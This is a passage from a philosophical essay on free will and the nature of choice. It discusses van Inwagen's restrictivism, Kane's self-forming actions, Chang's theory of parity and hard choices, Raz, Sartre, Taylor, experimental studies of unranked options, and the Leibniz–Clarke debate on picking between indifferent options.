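The same reasoning applies to inclinations that nothing opposes. A man called Nightingale is waiting anxiously for a phone call, and when the phone rings he wants very much to answer it and has no desire not to. At that moment he has no choice about having this desire, or about the fact that if he has it and nothing opposes it, he will pick up the receiver. So he has no choice about picking it up. The last case is an act that seems the obvious thing to do. Someone whose phone rings on an ordinary afternoon answers it without deliberating, and van Inwagen concludes that he could not have let it ring.

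So far the argument covers only people who see no reason to choose the other option. In his later account in *Thinking about Free Will*, Peter van Inwagen extends it to people who see considerations in favour of both options. He thinks that if one set seems clearly and decisively stronger, the person is unable to act on the other. This brings the argument much closer to Buchanan's. A complete utility function can combine many motives, as Vera's would if it covered salary, animals and research, so it need not resemble the will of a one-motive angel. But if Vera can see that her standard puts the slaughterhouse far below the other jobs, van Inwagen's extended argument implies that she can't take that job. Each time Sugden ordered coffee, he had the impression that he could have had a Coke, but on this view he was probably wrong.

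Fischer and Ravizza list three kinds of case in which restrictivism leaves people able to do otherwise:

- The options are interchangeable, as they are for Buridan's ass, the donkey of philosophical legend that stands between two identical piles of hay. Van Inwagen includes choices such as vanilla or chocolate ice cream, where the whole difference between the options is what the conflicting desires are about.
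- Duty or a general policy conflicts with what the person feels like doing.
- The person must choose between incommensurable values, the kind of conflict on which Chang builds her account of hard choices.

Speaks (2009), in the lecture notes *The scope of free will*, disagrees about the interchangeable options. He reports that van Inwagen denies we have a choice there too, apparently because we would have no basis for choosing. If Speaks is right, a tie gives a person no more freedom than a clear preference does, and only real conflicts leave room for choice.

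Restrictivism comes close to claiming that a person is free only when her standard is unsettled, but the two claims differ. Van Inwagen's test for a free choice is whether it still seems unclear to her which reasons should prevail once she has settled the purely factual questions. But her standard could rank two options even if she cannot see how. Suppose Vera knows every fact about two jobs and is committed to principles that favour one of them, but the principles are so complicated that she hasn't worked this out. Her standard is settled, yet she passes van Inwagen's test because neither job seems clearly better to her.

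Vander Laan (2001), in *A Regress Argument for Restrictive Incompatibilism*, reports that van Inwagen estimated, apparently not in print, that most people are free about three times a week. Vander Laan doesn't insist on that figure. Even someone who was free 32 times a day, for less than a minute each time, would be free for under four per cent of her waking hours.

### Is Beta valid?

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Beta. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin, though someone could have. No one had a choice about its not landing heads, since nobody can make it land heads. For the same reason, no one had a choice about its not landing tails. If Beta is valid, it follows that no one had a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But someone did, because tossing it would have made it land one way or the other.

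Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the meaning of N. On the new definition, a person has no choice about p only if p would still be true no matter which of her available actions she took. The coin is then no longer a counterexample, because it might have landed heads if someone had tossed it. The change preserves the form of the inference, but a defender of restrictivism now has to show that its premises are true in this stronger sense.

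### Fischer and Ravizza's replies

Fischer and Ravizza argue first that incompatibilists don't need Beta, the rule for transferring lack of choice from one fact to another. They can start from two principles instead. A person cannot do something if doing it would require the past to have been different, and she cannot do something if doing it would require a law of nature to be different. In a deterministic world, any act that a person doesn't perform would have required one or the other, so she could not have performed it, as incompatibilists claim.

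This answers van Inwagen's claim that every incompatibilist is committed to Beta, but it leaves open whether Beta is true. Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge this, and for the rest of their paper they suppose that Beta may be true. They then argue against the premise that Nightingale has no choice about whether an unopposed desire will lead him to answer.

They accept that nobody acts without some desire to do what he does. So Nightingale can't both let the phone ring and have no desire to let it ring. But it doesn't follow that, if he has no such desire now, he can't let it ring. Nobody can sit and stand at the same time, yet a man who is sitting can usually get up. Likewise, Nightingale may be able to acquire a new desire. He might start to worry that he isn't free, and want to let the phone ring five times to prove that he is. If he can form this desire and try to act on it, and would succeed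 if he tried, then he is able to let the phone ring even if the worry never occurs to him.

For indefensible acts, Fischer and Ravizza take their examples from Augustine and Dostoevsky. Augustine recalls in his *Confessions* that as a boy he stole pears he did not want because he loved the wrongdoing itself. In *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov finds the idea of killing a pawnbroker repulsive but kills her anyway, to learn whether he dares. These are good counterexamples to the slogan that no one can do what he considers morally reprehensible, but they are weaker against van Inwagen's careful version. That version covers only people with no desire to do the act, and both Augustine and Raskolnikov had such a desire. Fischer and Ravizza still need to show that a person without the desire can acquire it.

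They also reject the inference, which they find in Dennett and Susan Wolf, that if only a mad person would do something, only a mad person could. Wolf imagines a parent standing by while a house burns with her son inside. Only a mad parent would do this, but a sane one may still be able to. Likewise, being able to drink too much does not make someone a drunkard, and being able to run away does not make a soldier a coward.

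Their remaining objection concerns responsibility. Van Inwagen wants to say that people are rarely free but often to blame, so he traces blame back to earlier free choices. A drunk driver who can't swerve in time is to blame for killing a pedestrian because he could have avoided driving drunk. A corrupt middle-aged politician can't refuse a safe bribe, but he is still to blame when four children die in a building that broke the safety code, because the free choices he made as a young man corrupted him.

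Fischer and Ravizza answer that much of a person's character comes from upbringing. They imagine a young woman from a small rural town who has absorbed a mild patriotism without ever having to choose between it and anything else. On her first trip abroad, a foreign agent mistakes her for a soldier with secrets to sell, and she turns him down at once. Restrictivism implies that she could not have accepted. It also implies that she isn't responsible for refusing, since no earlier free choice produced her patriotism, and they think this contradicts how people treat one another. If van Inwagen replies that she must have faced many small conflicts while growing up, he gives up the claim that such conflicts are rare.

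The dilemma is serious, but the example is not ideal. Van Inwagen's tracing principle is about blame, and the young woman has done nothing blameworthy. People may be more willing to credit someone for good habits she never chose than to blame her for bad ones. If her upbringing had made her cruel, the example would test the principle directly, and people would probably disagree about it more.

### Can a person summon a desire she lacks?

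In a 1994 reply that Vander Laan quotes, van Inwagen agreed that a person could do something she has no desire to do if she could reach a potential motive for it from her present state of mind. But he found that such motives rarely existed in his own life, and he suspected that when they did, he often had no choice about acquiring them. Fischer and Ravizza answered that a person may be able to summon a motive even when it is far from her mind.

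Vander Laan thinks he can break this deadlock in van Inwagen's favour. Suppose a man's phone rings and he has no desire to let it ring. To let it ring, he must first form that desire. If forming a desire is something he does, then it too requires a prior desire, a desire to form the first one. He almost certainly lacks this as well, and to form it he would need yet another desire. Nobody can form an endless series of ever more complicated desires before the phone stops ringing. He can therefore let it ring only on the rare occasions when he already has one of the desires in the series.

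A desire can occur to someone without being summoned, as the worry about freedom might occur to Nightingale, but he has no way to bring it about himself. Vander Laan also considers whether the many kinds of rare occasion, taken together, are common, and he judges that they aren't.

His regress is a good answer to the claim that people can usually produce contrary desires at will. It doesn't support the claim that conflicts of motive are rare, which is a claim about how people live. Van Inwagen bases that claim on his own life, and Vander Laan bases it on his impression of ordinary days. Fischer and Ravizza suggest in a note that such conflicts may occur at least as often as the cases in which people are supposedly unfree. On this view, someone who finds it hard to get out of bed, eat sensibly and answer her emails could be free several times in one morning.

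The two sides still disagree. Van Inwagen writes that he has never found any force in his critics' arguments. He adds that Dennett, who rejects incompatibilism, also considers van Inwagen's arguments unanswerable, and thanked him for "the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism". Dennett's point was that if incompatibilism implies that a man can't let his phone ring, incompatibilism must be false. A reader who is more certain that Nightingale could have let his phone ring than that Beta-prime is valid has good reason to agree with Dennett.

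### Kane's businesswoman

The philosopher Robert Kane gives conflicts of motive a larger part in freedom. He thinks that a free agent must be ultimately responsible for some of what she does. By his definition, quoted in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (van Inwagen, 2025), she must be responsible to some degree for any condition, cause or motive that is a sufficient reason for her action. If her character was sufficient to make her act as she did, she must be partly responsible for her character, and therefore for earlier acts that formed it. Those acts may have had sufficient causes too, but the series has to end somewhere. Kane concludes that it ends in acts that had no sufficient cause or motive, which he calls self-forming actions.

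Kane recalls that in the 1960s philosophers assumed anyone who believed in this sort of freedom had to appeal to uncaused causes or immaterial minds. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996) and later work, he tries to explain it without them. His main example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and get help out of conscience, but she also wants to keep walking out of ambition. She is trying to make both choices at once, and each effort obstructs the other. Kane suggests that the conflict makes her brain sensitive enough for tiny undetermined events to affect which effort succeeds.

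Whether she stops for moral reasons or walks on out of ambition, she does what she was trying to do, for reasons she already had. Neither set of reasons was decisive beforehand, and she makes one prevail by choosing to act on it. Buchanan had said that people generate their utility functions by choosing but had not described how. Kane's theory is one proposal for how they might do so.

The usual objection is that the outcome is luck. Two worlds could be exactly alike until the moment of decision, when the woman stops in one and walks on in the other. Her character, reasons and efforts were the same in both, so nothing about her explains the difference. Van Inwagen imagines God returning the universe a thousand times to the moment before an undetermined decision. If the agent chose one way in about half the replays and the other way in the rest, an observer would conclude that each result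 was a matter of chance. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians, who believe in a kind of free will that determinism would rule out, cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes.

Wood describes the same difficulty for Satan. If none of Satan's desires led him to rebel, his rebellion would seem more like an accident than a decision. On Wood's reading, Anselm can reply that the choice expressed a desire Satan had. Kane gives a similar reply, and also argues that chance doesn't always remove responsibility. In his example, a man angrily swings his arm at a glass tabletop, and undetermined events in his nerves affect whether he hits it hard enough to break it. If it breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that it might not have.

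The example shows that a person can be responsible for an outcome that depended partly on chance. But the businesswoman, unlike the man, was trying to do two things, so her efforts do not explain why one succeeded and not the other. Kane can say that either result would be hers, because she wanted it and was trying for it. It is much less clear that *she* settled which reasons prevailed. In the experiment with the annoying sound, the digits of people's social security numbers influenced a price that their values had left open. If undetermined events in the woman's brain influence her choice in the same way, she may have little more say over it than those people had over the price.

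### What follows for choosing

Van Inwagen claims that, at best, few of the choices people make are *free*, not that people rarely choose. His later article also implies that a choice need not be free. In it, he imagines an agent in a deterministic world who deliberates about two courses of action and chooses one, and he asks whether she was able to pursue the other. If choosing one course required the ability to pursue the other, saying that she chose would already answer his question.

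The other arguments also concern something narrower than choice. Anselm says that the one-will angels could not be just or unjust, and Kane tries to explain ultimate responsibility. Someone could accept these arguments and still say that a person with a complete and obvious ranking of her options compares them and chooses the best, though she deserves no credit for it.

A critic would need the further premise that nobody chooses an option unless she is able to take another to reach Buchanan's conclusion. This premise has some support, since we speak of choosing *between* things. But Jones, in Frankfurt's example, could not have done otherwise, and it would be odd to say that he made no choice.

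Even with this extra premise, the argument would not single out agents with settled standards. If determinism is true, incompatibilists think that nobody can do otherwise, including people who can't rank their options. If determinism is false, van Inwagen's argument rules out alternatives only when it seems clear what to do, so an agent with a complete standard could still be free when it is hard to work out which option the standard favors. Kane's theory comes closest to supporting a special role for unsettled standards, because his businesswoman has to make one set of reasons prevail and an agent with a complete ranking does not. If he is right that she does this herself, she makes a kind of choice that such an agent never makes, though the agent may still make ordinary choices.

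## The case from hard choices

Kane tried to explain how a person could make one set of reasons prevail over another, but his explanation depended on undetermined events in the brain. Ruth Chang describes a similar power that does not require indeterminism. She thinks that when a person's reasons favour neither of two options, the person can make it true that she has more reason to take one of them. Joseph Raz agrees that reasons often fail to single out one option, but he thinks the will then simply selects one. Chang and Raz both reject the common view that a rational person finds out what she has most reason to do and does it.

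### Why some choices are hard

In *Hard Choices*, Chang asks what makes a choice hard when each option, such as one of two careers, is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. She argues against the usual explanation, ignorance, on the grounds that some hard choices concern matters on which a person's own judgement is authoritative. Such choices can be more serious than choosing a dessert. A patient may have to choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. She is the authority on which would hurt more, and she could reasonably judge that neither is less painful and that they are not equally painful.

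People have no such authority over how a career will turn out. For these choices, Chang argues that the right standard is practical certainty, which falls short of knowledge and depends on what is at stake. Someone on her way to work who is fairly sure she switched off the kitchen lights can reasonably carry on, but she would need to be much surer that she hadn't left a baby in a parked car. Chang thinks people can be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that the two are not equal, and she extends this explanation to cases in which they are less sure. But practical certainty becomes harder to reach as the stakes rise, so her argument is weakest for choices about careers and marriage, the ones she most wants to explain.

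Another common explanation of hard choices is that the values have no shared unit. Nobody can say that the intellectual satisfaction of philosophy is 1.18 times as great as the financial security of law. Chang accepts this, but points out that people can compare things without a unit. A lifetime's achievement adds more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, and anyone would find the choice between them easy.

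Chang argues that the options in a hard choice can be compared, because people could not choose between them rationally otherwise, and she assumes that they can. After a struggle, people sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one option. Raz had tried to explain how a choice between incomparable options could be rational, using the example of a pear and a banana. In his view, wanting the pear is no reason to think it better, but it can still make choosing the pear rational. Chang replies that if the want matters, it should have counted when the person compared the fruit, and the pear would then have been better. If it doesn't matter, bringing it in afterwards changes the question.

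Chang adds that when options are equal, a person who picks one relies on a conclusion about how they compare. When options are incomparable, there is no such conclusion, and the person can only "plump", by which Chang means select arbitrarily and outside the scope of rational agency. Choosing a career does not seem to be like that. Those who think reason can permit an option without ranking it, such as Raz, will not accept this last argument.

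### A fourth way to compare

Chang concludes that the options in hard choices are on a par. To explain how two things can be comparable without one being better or the two being equal, she asks whether the difference in value between them favours one of them, and whether it has any size. Lemon sorbet differs a great deal in tastiness from a saucer of mud, and the difference favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. The difference between the sorbet and the apple pie favours neither, but Chang thinks it is greater than zero because they are delicious in such different ways. Each relation calls for its own response:

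| How A compares with B | Which one the difference favours | Size of the difference | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | A | above zero | choose A |
| Equally good | neither | zero | pick either |
| On a par | neither | above zero | commit to one or drift into one |
| Incomparable | no difference to assess | none | plump for either |

Two things are likely to be on a par if they have roughly the same overall value but very different qualities. Chang's example is a pair of student essays that both deserve a B. One is original but poorly developed, and the other is well written but repeats what the class had covered.

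Many people find it hard to understand how a difference could have size but no direction. Chang thinks this is because they assume values work like weights, where one thing must be heavier than another, lighter or the same. She is right that this assumption needs an argument. Her own account also relies on readers finding the examples of essays and desserts convincing, since she does not derive parity from anything more basic.

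### Committing and drifting

If two careers are on a par, a person still has to do something. Chang distinguishes *given* reasons, which come from facts or desires, from *will-based* reasons, which come from the person's own will. When the given reasons are on a par, the person can create a will-based reason for taking one option by committing to a feature of it. Vera, the vet, might commit to the chance to study one disease for years. That chance already counted in favour of the university post, but her commitment gives her a further reason to take it, so she may then have most reason to accept.

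Chang compares this with what people do when they commit themselves to a spouse, a political cause or learning the piano. Such a commitment differs from a promise, which someone else must accept. It also does not bind the person later, since she can withdraw it a moment afterwards if she can no longer stand behind it. Chang thinks no combination of beliefs, desires, intentions and plans amounts to a commitment of this kind, because committing involves willing something to be a reason.

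Vera could also drift. She might take the university post because that offer came first, or because it would please her parents, without putting herself behind either consideration. Drifting is also rational, since she does not go against her given reasons. Chang remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters". Over time, a person's commitments and drifting make her rationally different from other people who faced the same options. This can happen in small matters, such as hairstyles, as well as large ones.

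The theory appeals partly because it avoids two extremes. Chang thinks that if all reasons were given to us from outside, we would be slaves to them, as Kant warned. If they all came from the will, a person could create a reason to commit murder just by willing it. In Chang's theory, given reasons rule out murder, and the will adds reasons only when the given ones leave the options on a par.

Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, doubts that people have this power. Someone who promises a friend £10 gains a reason to hand it over because her promise changes the facts. A commitment is supposed to change how much the existing facts count, which Elson finds harder to accept. Limiting the power to hard choices prevents it from creating reasons for murder, but doesn't make it less mysterious to someone who doubts that willing can create reasons at all.

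Elson also examines an argument from Chang's earlier work. People often keep deliberating after they have concluded that neither option is better and that the two are not equal, and this doesn't seem irrational. They can't be trying to discover which is better, so Chang suggested that they may be creating reasons. Elson responds with cases in which one option *is* better and it still makes sense to keep deliberating. While planning a trip to Texas, he found what seemed to be the best travel insurance, searched for longer, and then bought the same policy. He also imagines a prisoner who must wait an hour before escaping and is certain that hitting a guard with a flowerpot would work better than locking him in the bathroom, but may reasonably spend the hour going over the plan. But it would be silly to agonise over two bunches of bananas, one slightly riper and the other bigger, even if neither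 was better overall. Whether to keep deliberating seems to depend on whether more thought is worthwhile, so the fact that people do it is poor evidence that they are creating reasons.

### Raz and the options that reason permits

Bridges (2023), in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, quotes Raz's "basic belief" that people normally face several options supported by reasons, none better supported than the others. Raz uses this belief to reject what he calls the rationalist conception of agency, in which people typically act on what they take to be the strongest reason. In the "classical" conception he prefers, people typically choose from the options they consider eligible, meaning that no other option is better supported.

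As Elson reconstructs it, Raz's argument for the basic belief is that only desires could rank nearly all of the options that other considerations leave unranked, but wanting something is not a reason to have it. Reasons will therefore usually leave a person with several eligible options. Anyone who thinks that desires do provide reasons can resist this argument, and Elson is sympathetic to that view.

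Raz applies the same idea to morality. In Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, Captain Vere has a sailor hanged. The philosopher Peter Winch thought that this was the right thing for Vere to do, but that Winch himself would have found it morally impossible. Times Higher Education's *Charity or char* explains that Raz sees no puzzle in this. In his view, morality establishes which options are eligible, and after that a person just has to decide.

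Raz and Chang disagree about whether the decision changes Vera's reasons. Chang thinks that if Vera commits to research, she has more reason than before to go to the university. Raz thinks her reasons stay the same, and she goes because her will has selected one of two eligible jobs. A thick desire, his term for an attachment that her reasons allow but do not require, may partly explain her choice. In this report's terms, Chang's agent can resolve a hard choice, while Raz's agent does something closer to picking, although a want may move her where someone else would toss a coin.

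Bridges accepts the basic belief but thinks Raz draws the wrong conclusion from it. Raz assumes that a complete explanation of an action must explain why the person did that and not something else. Since her reasons do not explain this, he brings in a will that operates partly on its own. Suppose a woman drives into town to get a haircut. Her reason explains why she drove, and that may be all we wanted to know. She may have nothing to say about why she did not take the train, and Bridges doubts that there must always be something to say. If he is right, we can explain an action without a separate act of will, even when the person had several eligible options.

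### Sartre's student

Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, gives the will a much larger role. During the war, a student came to him for advice. The student wanted to join the Free French in England to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. His father was inclined to collaborate and had quarrelled with his mother, who now lived only for her remaining son. Staying would certainly help her, but if he left, he might spend months in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in an office.

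Sartre argues that no moral doctrine could settle the student's choice. Under Christian doctrine he should love his neighbour, but his neighbour might be his mother or the men who were fighting. Kant would tell him never to treat people merely as means, but he would risk treating the soldiers that way if he stayed and his mother that way if he left.

The student thought he might follow whichever feeling was stronger. Sartre replied that the student could know he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying, so the feeling could not guide his choice. Even choosing an adviser committed him, since he would already know roughly what a priest in the Resistance would say. Sartre's only advice was "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

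Sartre denies that this makes the choice a whim. The student is in a definite situation that he did not choose, he cannot avoid responding to it, and he must take responsibility for his response. Sartre compares the student to a painter. Nobody can say in advance which picture a painter ought to paint, but people don't call the finished picture arbitrary.

Sartre's example supports a weaker claim than he wants to make. When he says that values may be too abstract to decide a particular case, he grants that the student has values and denies only that they settle his choice. Raz and Chang could agree with that. But elsewhere in the lecture, Sartre says that people choose without any pre-established value, and that an option has value only because someone chooses it. This implies that the student's mother had no claim on him until he gave her one through his choice.

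### Taylor's objection

Charles Taylor attacked this second claim in "Responsibility for Self" (1976). According to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, he introduced the term "strong evaluation" in that paper. By this he meant judging desires as worthy or unworthy, not just stronger or weaker. Taylor argued that the student has a dilemma only because both obligations bind him before he chooses. If his choices created these obligations, he could end the dilemma by deciding that his mother's needs did not count. He could also create an agonising moral dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream.

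Taylor also asked what a person would be doing if he chose his most basic values by no standard. He might go with whatever attracted him, but then he would be consulting his inclinations. Or he might ignore what made either option desirable, but then it would be hard to understand what he did as a choice. City Journal's *Charles Taylor at 90* describes a related argument about modern individualism. If values are right merely because a person chooses them, it no longer matters what she chooses, so choice becomes insignificant.

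Chang is less exposed to this objection because her agents never choose without a standard. Whatever Vera wills, her given reasons place the slaughterhouse last and the other two jobs in the same range. If she commits, it is to something that already made one job attractive, such as the research. Chang agrees with much of Taylor's criticism. She reads Sartre as holding that there are no reasons before choice, and says that his student would therefore be plumping.

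Vera's given reasons equally allow her to commit to research or to treating animals. If she has no further reason to make one commitment rather than the other, her commitment looks like the unguided movement that Taylor described, though within much narrower limits. Chang can reply that the commitment is intelligible because Vera can say what she finds worth standing for. This makes it a better candidate for a choice than Sartre's invention, but a critic may still ask what Vera did beyond picking.

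### Vagueness or ignorance

Chang's theory requires that neither option is better. John Broome thinks that in such cases it is vague which option is better. A man of medium height may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, because the word "tall" has no exact boundary. In the same way, there may be no definite answer to whether Stonehenge is more impressive than St Peter's. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, points out that the small-improvement test cannot distinguish vagueness from incomparability. Vera's reaction to the extra £1,000 is therefore compatible with Broome's view.

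Elson, who shares that view, describes an unranked pair as one that several complete rankings order differently, when nothing determines which ranking is correct. In Vera's case, these are the five rankings her standard allows, so the standard is really unsettled. Thoma's flat hunter, who had no exact view of how much commuting a bigger flat was worth, fits this description well.

But vagueness leaves Vera with much less to do than Chang thinks. She may take either job, since nobody could truthfully tell her that she ought to have taken the other. She can make her standard more precise, but this is like deciding where "tall" begins. Elson allows that, if desires provide reasons, she could also change her reasons by changing what she wants. She might see a therapist to strengthen her desire to do research, though this would work by ordinary psychological causes and might fail.

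Chang objects that if it were merely indeterminate what to do, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice would no longer be hard. Elson answers that people hesitate over vague boundaries even when any answer will do. Most people asked to find the shortest tall man in a crowded room, with a charge of £1 for every extra millimetre, would probably think for some time before choosing someone more or less arbitrarily. If he is right, we cannot use the feeling that a choice is hard to determine whether the options are on a par.

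The philosopher Donald Regan defends the remaining explanation, that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, although people may not know which. On this view, hard choices are only epistemically open. Chang objects in *The Possibility of Parity* that defenders of such views assume what they need to prove. They infer from the options being comparable that one must be better or the two equal, which follows only if there is no fourth relation such as parity.

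Even if Regan is correct, some people's standards may be unsettled, because his view is about what is good, not what people prefer. One job may in fact be better while Vera's preferences are incomplete. Her standard is then settled if it consists of the reasons that really apply to her, but not if it consists of her own preferences, since she still ranks neither job above the other. She doesn't know which job is better, but that ranking isn't part of her preferences. The ignorance explanation is therefore a stronger objection to Chang's claim about reasons than to Buchanan's claim about utility functions.

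### How people respond to unranked options

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested whether ordinary people treat some options as unranked. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the hard case, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist. In the easy case, 97 compared careers at two law firms. Participants said whether the first option was better, worse, or neither. They answered again after the experimenters added two holidays to the first option.

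Of those who had said "neither" about the two firms, about 85 per cent switched to the firm with more holidays, as would be expected if they had thought the firms equally good. In the hard case, 33 of the 42 people who had said "neither" said it again when law came with the extra holidays. A second experiment compared an evening with friends to doing sports, then added a dollar to one option. Of the 41 people who had no preference at first, 60 per cent still had none. When the options were two fitness clubs, 77 per cent switched.

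The full test also requires people to prefer the improved option to the original. Of the 33 people who had twice said "neither" about law and art, 20 thought that law with extra holidays was better than law without them. This was not significantly above chance, though the 71 per cent in the second experiment was. Messerli and Reuter say that these people violated transitivity, but nobody's preferences were cyclical. The judgement that neither option was better did not carry over from one pair to the next.

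The results show that people distinguish hard cases from ties, but not why they do. Messerli and Reuter think the results count against the ignorance explanation, because most people know what an evening with friends is like, and because someone who was merely unsure of her preference should have noticed it once there was an incentive. However, a person who is very unsure how two evenings compare will still be unsure when one of them comes with a dollar. Some participants may also have said "neither" because they could not answer "I don't know".

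In a third experiment, 71 people who ranked neither law nor architecture above the other said how many extra holidays one career would have to offer for them to choose it. The average was about nine. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would choose based on the holidays alone, so those who cared more about holidays should need fewer of them. They found almost no correlation between the two (−0.07), and concluded that the careers were roughly comparable, as Chang's theory implies. This support is weak because the sample was small and people who care a lot about holidays may also care more about other things that careers provide.

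In a later paper, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) report experiments that challenge the common assumption that it is inappropriate to settle hard choices by a random procedure. If most people are willing to toss a coin, philosophers have less reason to think that hard choices call for something more than picking.

Psychologists have also begun to doubt that people measure everything on one scale. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, describe a university choosing between two candidates for a research and teaching post. One has the better publication record, with an h-index (a citation measure) of 62 against 40. The other has the better teaching ratings, 7 out of 10 against 4. Walasek and Brown argue that the selectors have no common measure, such as overall "academic quality", for trading research off against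 teaching, so if they consider only these two candidates, they must decide which of the two to go by. They admit that it is hard to prove that no common scale exists. Their case rests on the many inconsistencies in people's choices, which would be less surprising if there were no such scale.

### Are easy choices still choices?

Chang accepts that people choose in easy cases. *Hard Choices* counts taking the better option as a rational response, just as committing is. She claims that people govern themselves most fully when their options are on a par, because only then do they help to determine what they have most reason to do. Raz's claim is about what is normal, and he too allows that reasons sometimes favour one option.

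Buchanan's conclusion would need a further premise, perhaps that an agent chooses only if she adds something to her reasons. Drifting is a counterexample within Chang's own theory. If Vera drifts into the university post, she creates no reason for taking it, yet Chang says that people who drift choose intentionally. So the fact that Vera also creates no reason when she accepts £41,000 over £40,000 for the same post does not show that she isn't choosing.

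A defender might say instead that choosing requires more than one eligible option, whether or not the agent adds a reason. That would count drifting as choosing, but not the pay rise. It would also count a shopper taking one of two identical cans of beans, though her standard is settled and the cans are tied. It would be strange if she chose her beans but did not choose when she turned down a bribe because taking it was clearly wrong.

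Sartre connects easy choices with hard ones in another way. He thinks a conscious decision to marry or join a party usually expresses an earlier, more spontaneous decision about who to be. An easy choice could then belong to the agent because her earlier decision made it easy. Chang's theory allows something similar, since Vera may find later job offers easy to rank once she has committed to research. This looser version of the demand for an unsettled standard is more plausible for careers than for drinks. Sugden never decided to dislike the taste of Coke, yet he seems to choose when he orders coffee.

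The stricter version, on which choosing requires unranked options, also has an odd consequence. In Messerli and Reuter's first experiment, 57 of the 99 people who compared law with art said that one career was better, so on this version they would not be choosing if they decided between the two. Someone who had always known that she wanted to be an artist would not be choosing when she became one, but someone who could not decide and drifted into law would be.

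## The case that choosing needs a settled standard

Many philosophers would deny that a shopper chooses when she takes one of two identical cans of beans. In their view, a person chooses an option only if she takes it for a reason that favours it over the others. Buchanan, by contrast, thought that people have nothing left to choose once their values rank every option. If both views were right, nobody would ever choose anything, because a person's values either favour one option over the others or they don't.

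### Picking

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave the distinction its usual names in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). A person chooses when she decides based on reasons, and picks when she is strictly indifferent between the options. Their example is a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans. Ullmann-Margalit thinks picking is pervasive, especially in commercial societies, where life would be much harder if people tried to choose every time.

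Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Opting* describes a bowl of sweets that look identical to you. You may take only one and would rather have one than none, so you have a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take any particular one. Picking isn't always trivial. Someone who must open one of two doors, and has no idea which leads to the far better outcome, can only pick. People also pick when reasons exist but aren't worth looking for, as when a traveller books a hotel without comparing it closely with the others.

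When two cans tie, the shopper's standard is settled but doesn't favour either one. So the claim that choosing needs a settled standard must mean that it needs a standard that favours one of the options. Neither ties nor hard choices meet this condition. On this view, Vera would be picking rather than choosing if she took the university post over the practice, however long she had thought about it.

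Buridan's ass starves between two piles of hay because nothing inclines it towards either. Shoppers faced with identical cans still take one, so people must be able to take an option that no reason favours. This ability may not require a special power to move oneself without a reason. *The Concept of Picking* proposes that an agent whose reasons don't settle the choice falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. A shopper might take the can nearest her hand.

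Near the end of their paper, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser briefly suggest that people may pick even in some of their most significant decisions, and that picking may underlie what we are "at the core of our being".

*What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* argues that choosing an option that is no better than the others is possible and perfectly reasonable. The dispute is partly about words, because "choosing" here includes picking. But it is also about whether someone who takes an option that nothing favours is controlling what she does or leaving it to chance.

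### Leibniz and Clarke on God's reasons

In November 1715 the German philosopher G. W. Leibniz wrote to Caroline, Princess of Wales, to warn her about Isaac Newton's theology. Samuel Clarke, Newton's parish priest, replied. They wrote five letters each before Leibniz died a year later. Leibniz and Clarke's *Correspondence* (2000) collects them.

Leibniz and Clarke both accepted that nothing happens without a sufficient reason why it is so and not otherwise. Clarke added that the reason is sometimes just God's will. Suppose God creates three exactly similar particles and can line them up in one order or the reverse, with nothing to favour either. Clarke thought God could still choose one. He argued that if God could not act without something to favour one order, as a balance cannot tip without a heavier weight on one side, God would have no power of choosing and fate would govern everything.

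Leibniz answered that among absolutely indifferent things "there is no choice at all", because a choice must rest on some reason. He thought a will that moved without a motive would be no better than chance. Since God does nothing without a reason, Leibniz concluded, he would never put three identical particles in any order, and so he never made any. To show how rare perfect likeness is, Leibniz recalled a gentleman who told Princess Sophia that he could find two identical leaves in the garden at Herrenhausen. She challenged him to do it, and he searched for a long time without success.

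Leibniz had dealt with Buridan's ass in the same way in a 1707 letter to Pierre Coste, excerpted in *From Leibniz's third letter to Clarke*. He argued that no line through the donkey could divide the universe into matching halves, because the universe has no centre. Something will always differ between the two sides, and small impressions that the donkey does not notice will incline it one way.

This may well be true of donkeys and shoppers, but it doesn't give them a reason. A shopper may reach for a can because it catches the light, even though it is no better than the cans beside it. Leibniz counted such inclinations as motives, so he could say that she chooses the can, but by Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's test she is still picking.

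Clarke had a good reply that does not depend on whether perfect ties exist. A person can have a strong reason to act even if she has no reason to prefer one of two equally good ways of doing so. God may have had good reasons to create all three particles, and he had to put them in some order. Leibniz objected that every action is particular, so anyone with a sufficient reason to act must also have a sufficient reason to act in a particular way. Leibniz was right that you can't take a sweet without taking a particular one, but it doesn't follow that you have a reason for taking that one.

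Clarke and Leibniz disagreed less than Clarke's talk of fate suggests. Clarke accepted that a perfectly wise agent will always follow any difference between the options, and he wanted God only to be able to break ties. *Was Clarke a Voluntarist?* stresses his distinction between being active and being passive. In his last letter, Clarke wrote that the only real question about liberty is whether the cause of an action is in the agent or in something that operates on him.

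Leibniz had two answers to the charge that his God is not free. The first distinguishes absolute necessity from moral necessity. A thing is absolutely necessary if its opposite implies a contradiction. A wise being's choice of the best is only morally necessary, because the worse options remain possible in themselves. In his phrase, motives "incline without necessitating". This distinction doesn't help much, because it also applies to a falling stone, which could have risen without contradiction but didn't choose to fall.

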